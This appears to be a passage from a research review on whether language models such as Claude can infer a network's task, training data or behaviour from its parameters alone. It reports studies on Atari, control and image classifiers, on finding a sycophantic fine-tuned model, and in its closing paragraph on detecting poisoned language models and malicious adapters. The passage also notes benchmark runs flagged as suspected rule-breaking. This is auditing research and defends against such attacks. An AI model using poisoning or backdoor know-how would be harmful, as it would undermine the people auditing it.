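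Claude reads the network's parameters only in the first step, to estimate how important each input is. A byte with large parameters can affect the network's choice of action more than one with small parameters. Claude can't tell from the parameters that byte 99 has anything to do with a ball. If Breakout's programmers had stored the ball's position in byte 20, Claude could still have found that byte, but remembering the usual layout would not have helped it work out what the byte stored.

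Something similar happened with Ms. Pac-Man, where Claude found the bytes with the largest parameters but didn't recall a game whose memory layout matched them. In seven attempts, including two on reordered copies, it answered Breakout three times, Montezuma's Revenge twice, and Frostbite and Asterix once each. In 18 of the 30 responses in this experiment, Claude openly relied on a remembered memory layout.

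Freeway required less recall of this kind. The player moves a chicken up the screen across a road. In the network's last layer, every action that includes "up" had a positive bias, a constant that favours the action whatever the input. Claude quoted these constants exactly.

The size of an input's first-layer parameters is only a rough guide to its importance, because its effect also depends on how much the input varies. Kundu's later tests include a network for MountainCar, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One input had parameters of up to 17, compared with at most 0.8 for the others. Claude correctly identified it as the car's velocity, which never exceeds 0.07. This input therefore adds at most $17 \times 0.07$, or about 1.2, to a unit in the first layer. An input that reaches 1 with a parameter of 0.8 adds 0.8, which is not much less. Later layers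 can also cancel an input's effect on the first layer.

Kundu confirmed Claude's arithmetic by comparing its picks with the true sizes of the parameters. One could test whether byte 99 matters as much as its parameters suggest by holding it constant during a game and counting how often the network's action changes.

### What the two controls can detect

Claude recognised all ten untrained networks in Kundu's study as untrained, with confidence of 0.80 to 0.90, so it doesn't invent a task for every set of numbers. But random starting values are easy to recognise if you know how common software generates them. The PyTorch library, for example, draws the starting parameters of an ordinary layer with $n$ inputs from between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. With ten inputs, the limits are about ±0.32. Claude cited such limits, and in one case noticed that every bias was exactly zero. This control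 doesn't test whether Claude can name the right task for a trained network.

Reordering the hidden units is also a weak test, as Kundu acknowledges. Claude was right on six of eight reordered Atari networks, about the same rate as before. But $s_i$ is a sum of squares, so reordering the units doesn't change it, and the same bytes stand out. A language model that looks only at which inputs have large parameters will pass this test without understanding anything else about the network.

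Goworek and colleagues' shuffling is more informative because it destroys the pattern but leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. It shows that the pattern contributed to the answer, but not how much of the answer came from the explainer's own knowledge. To measure that, the experimenter has to give the explainer a network whose most obvious description is wrong, which Kundu did partly by accident.

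### Answers that came from the explainer's expectations

Kundu trained networks on four standard control tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), getting a car out of a valley (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The tasks have different numbers of inputs and actions, which would reveal which task a network was trained on, so Kundu padded every network to eight inputs and four actions. LunarLander already has eight inputs and four actions, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

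A second design used ten inputs and five actions, the same numbers as another benchmark, a multiplayer game called simple_adversary. Claude named simple_adversary in 21 of 28 attempts. Across the two designs, 47 of 56 answers named the benchmark with the same numbers of inputs and actions as the network. Only seven of the 47 were right, all for the LunarLander network in the first design.

Claude had evidence against these answers. CartPole has only two real actions, so the padded network in the first design treats actions 0 and 2 as the same, and does the same with 1 and 3. Claude noticed the matching pairs every time but took them for LunarLander's two side engines.

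In the second design, Claude was right in all seven responses that mentioned padding or unused inputs and wrong in the other 21. The unused inputs are detectable because training leaves them alone. The gradient for the parameter between input $i$ and unit $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = x_i\,\delta_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the input's value and $\delta_j$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the total signal reaching unit $j$. An unused input is always zero, so its gradient is zero at every step and its parameters keep their starting values. In these networks, the rows of starting values were at right angles to each other. One response reasoned that untouched rows should still be at right angles, found that six inputs had changed, and correctly concluded that the task was Acrobot, which has six.

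Claude could therefore look beyond the network's shape when it searched for the right clue. Correct answers in this design took 5,600 to 28,800 output tokens, while answers naming simple_adversary took about 2,000. More reasoning may have produced both the observation and the right answer, so telling Claude to look for unused inputs might not have worked as well. That hint would also have given away part of the solution.

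Kundu's three text models, which learned from Python code, English, and Japanese written in the Latin alphabet, provide the clearest contrast between reading and guessing. Kundu removed the layers that connect characters to the network's internal numbers and gave Claude the middle layers, about 7.1 million parameters. Claude could analyse them with Python but couldn't run them. In all 15 attempts, it said the model had learned from English.

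Claude found a useful clue here too when it estimated how many distinct characters each model used. It got about 75 to 100 for the Python model and 26 to 38 for the other two. The higher figure points to Python because source code uses many symbols. But Claude argued that the pattern was too gradual for code, and it never considered romanised Japanese.

In the same 15 sessions, Claude found each model's main copying head, a component that helps the model repeat earlier text. For example, if a passage contains "caciocavallo" and the model later reaches "caciocav", a copying head uses the first occurrence to make "a" more likely. Claude found these heads by multiplying matrices of parameters, a method human researchers had already published. Kundu then measured the heads by running the full models. Every head Claude named copied more strongly than every head it left out, although some of those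 it named for Python and English were weak.

Claude described part of the network's computation correctly but got its training data wrong. Astra had shown a milder version of this gap in the MIT study. The copying heads it identified matched the measurements exactly, and it named all three languages correctly, but Maier notes that its confidence in the languages was only 0.48 to 0.62 with three candidates. Kundu gave Claude no list of candidates, which made the question harder.

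Claude also gave a default answer for one of the image generators. It named squares and triangles correctly in four out of five attempts each, but all seven responses for the circle generator described handwritten digits, apparently because small greyscale image generators usually learn digits. Under Kundu's rules, two of the seven counted as correct because they mentioned a ring. Kundu kept the rules and reported the problem. Fixing the rules in advance prevented later adjustments but didn't guarantee that the rules were good.

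The table compares these answers with Claude's confidence. The second column leaves out the reordered copies, and the third includes them.

| What Claude had to name | Right | Most common default | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game | 14 of 20 | Breakout, 9 of 28 | 0.71 when right, 0.23 when wrong |
| Control task, first design | 7 of 20 | LunarLander, 26 of 28 | About 0.82 when wrong, no higher when right |
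| Control task, second design | 6 of 20 | simple_adversary, 21 of 28 | 0.67 when right, 0.35 when wrong |
| Shape an image generator draws | 9 of 15 | Handwritten digits, 11 of 21 | 0.35 to 0.6 either way |
| Language of the training text | 5 of 15 | English, 15 of 15 | 0.3 to 0.4 throughout |

The language model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy for the Atari games, a weaker guide in the second control design, and useless in the first, where the network's shape exactly matched a well-known benchmark. High confidence may therefore mean only that the network looks familiar, though a user can still take low confidence as a warning.

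### Image classifiers with unexpected labels

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether the explainer gets its answer from what it already knows about public datasets. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters on five datasets and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every parameter as text. Claude had no tools, and the prompt named neither the dataset nor the classes.

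| Training images | Classifier's accuracy | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90%, 92% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 98% | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80%, 85% |
| Cats and dogs | 88% | A set of real and AI-made images; cats and dogs | 30%, 35% |
| Fast food | 53% to 58% | CIFAR-10 | 45%, 50%, 60% |
| SAT-6 (satellite images) | 99.6% | Animal photographs from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

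Claude had real evidence that the networks were trained on CIFAR-10. A classifier's outputs are only numbered, so output 0 means "airplane" by convention. In these networks, the last layer's parameters separated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In CIFAR-10's standard order, those four are the vehicles and the rest are animals.

Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changed only the numbering. Claude found the group in its new position but still concluded that the outputs followed the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong, for instance mistaking automobile and truck for deer and horse. Someone who had traced the features from the pixels to the outputs could have recognised the vehicles under any numbering. Claude had read the grouping from the parameters but taken the class names from memory. In another session it made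 this distinction itself, explaining that it relied on the standard order to tell a cat from a dog.

When Ahmed shuffled the numbers within each layer, Claude reported that the grouping had disappeared, and its confidence fell to 45%. Its best guess was still CIFAR-10, partly because that dataset is so common.

Claude found a feature in the satellite classifier that responds to dark green and correctly worked out that it favours output 4, which stands for trees, but Claude called that output "frog". It also noticed that the outputs for buildings and roads, 1 and 3, are closely related, but called them "cat" and "dog". The prompt had asked for a description of the images and made naming the dataset optional, so Claude wasn't choosing a famous dataset just because the question required a name.

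Claude was much better at working out details of the training procedure. Ahmed stopped one satellite classifier after three training steps, and on one version of it Claude inferred about three steps. The clue comes from batch normalisation, a layer that keeps a running estimate of how much its inputs vary. In PyTorch, the estimate starts at 1, and each step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new measurement. Where the new measurements are close to zero, three steps leave

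$$0.9^3 = 0.729.$$

The calculation requires knowing PyTorch's defaults, but the number of steps comes from the network. Ahmed also checked 164 items that Claude quoted from the parameters in 12 sessions, each a value or small group of values. He found only two mismatches, so misreading the numbers can't explain the wrong labels.

Ahmed concludes that Claude gets the structure from the network but supplies most of the names itself. Claude gave different answers for CIFAR-10 and KMNIST classifiers with the same shape and prompt, so it must have used the parameters, not just the shape, to choose between familiar datasets. This reliance on familiar datasets seriously limits how well the method can identify what a developer trained on. If a company trains a classifier on private photographs, the explainer may name whichever public dataset they most resemble.

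The audit is small. Ahmed ran most conditions, including the reordered labels, only once, and every classifier took images of the same size. The prompts for the fast-food and KMNIST results in the table invited Claude to name a well-known dataset. Tracing 125,000 numbers through several layers without a calculator may also be impossible for any reader. Claude described reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the layers in between, so the audit doesn't show how well Claude would do using code. As a more direct test, Ahmed proposes giving the model one input and asking for the network's exact outputs.

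### Looking for a suspected behaviour

Parameter reading may be more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for answering open questions about training data. Kundu gave Claude three pairs of fine-tuned language models, with 270 million parameters in each model. Both models in a pair were trained on the same questions in the same order, along with a user's suggested answer, but one learned to give the right answer and the other to repeat the suggestion. From the parameters alone, Claude identified the model that repeated suggestions in all six attempts. Astra had failed in all four attempts in the MIT version.

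Claude looked for attention heads that copy answer labels such as "B" or "3" from the prompt to the output, which made sense because it already knew what behaviour to look for. Kundu had also given it the model's vocabulary and the table linking words to internal numbers, so it could test whether heads copied particular labels. Astra may have been given less. The two attempts on each pair gave the same result for the same reason, so the evidence is closer to three successes out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

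Claude was less successful at locating the behaviour. Kundu checked whether the heads it named attended much more to the user's suggestion in the flattering model. None of the six answers Claude gave from parameters alone passed, while all six passed when it could run the models and see their attention. Claude may still have named the right heads from parameters alone, because it had claimed that they copy labels and the test measured only what they attend to. Disabling the heads would have settled the question, but Kundu didn't try that.

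In larger comparisons, models that can use code vary widely in ability. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets ten parameter-reading tasks in which agents can analyse the parameters but not run the network. One task is to compare a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning and identify the concept it was taught. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.470. These are minimum scores, because runs suspected of breaking the rules count as zero until someone reviews them.

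Marasini and colleagues generate new networks from fresh random seeds and rearrange their internal dimensions, so a model can't succeed by remembering a particular network. The clues that misled Claude in the other studies remain, because rearranging the inside of a network doesn't change the number of inputs or the order of the outputs.

Goworek and colleagues tried the harder task of detecting sabotage without running any code. Astra picked out a small language model poisoned during its original training in all ten runs, and one poisoned by later training in seven of ten. It also identified a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. But it never found the trigger for the bad behaviour or described the behaviour itself. An auditor could use such a result to decide which model to investigate, but would then have to run that model or examine its training data to learn what the poisoning does.
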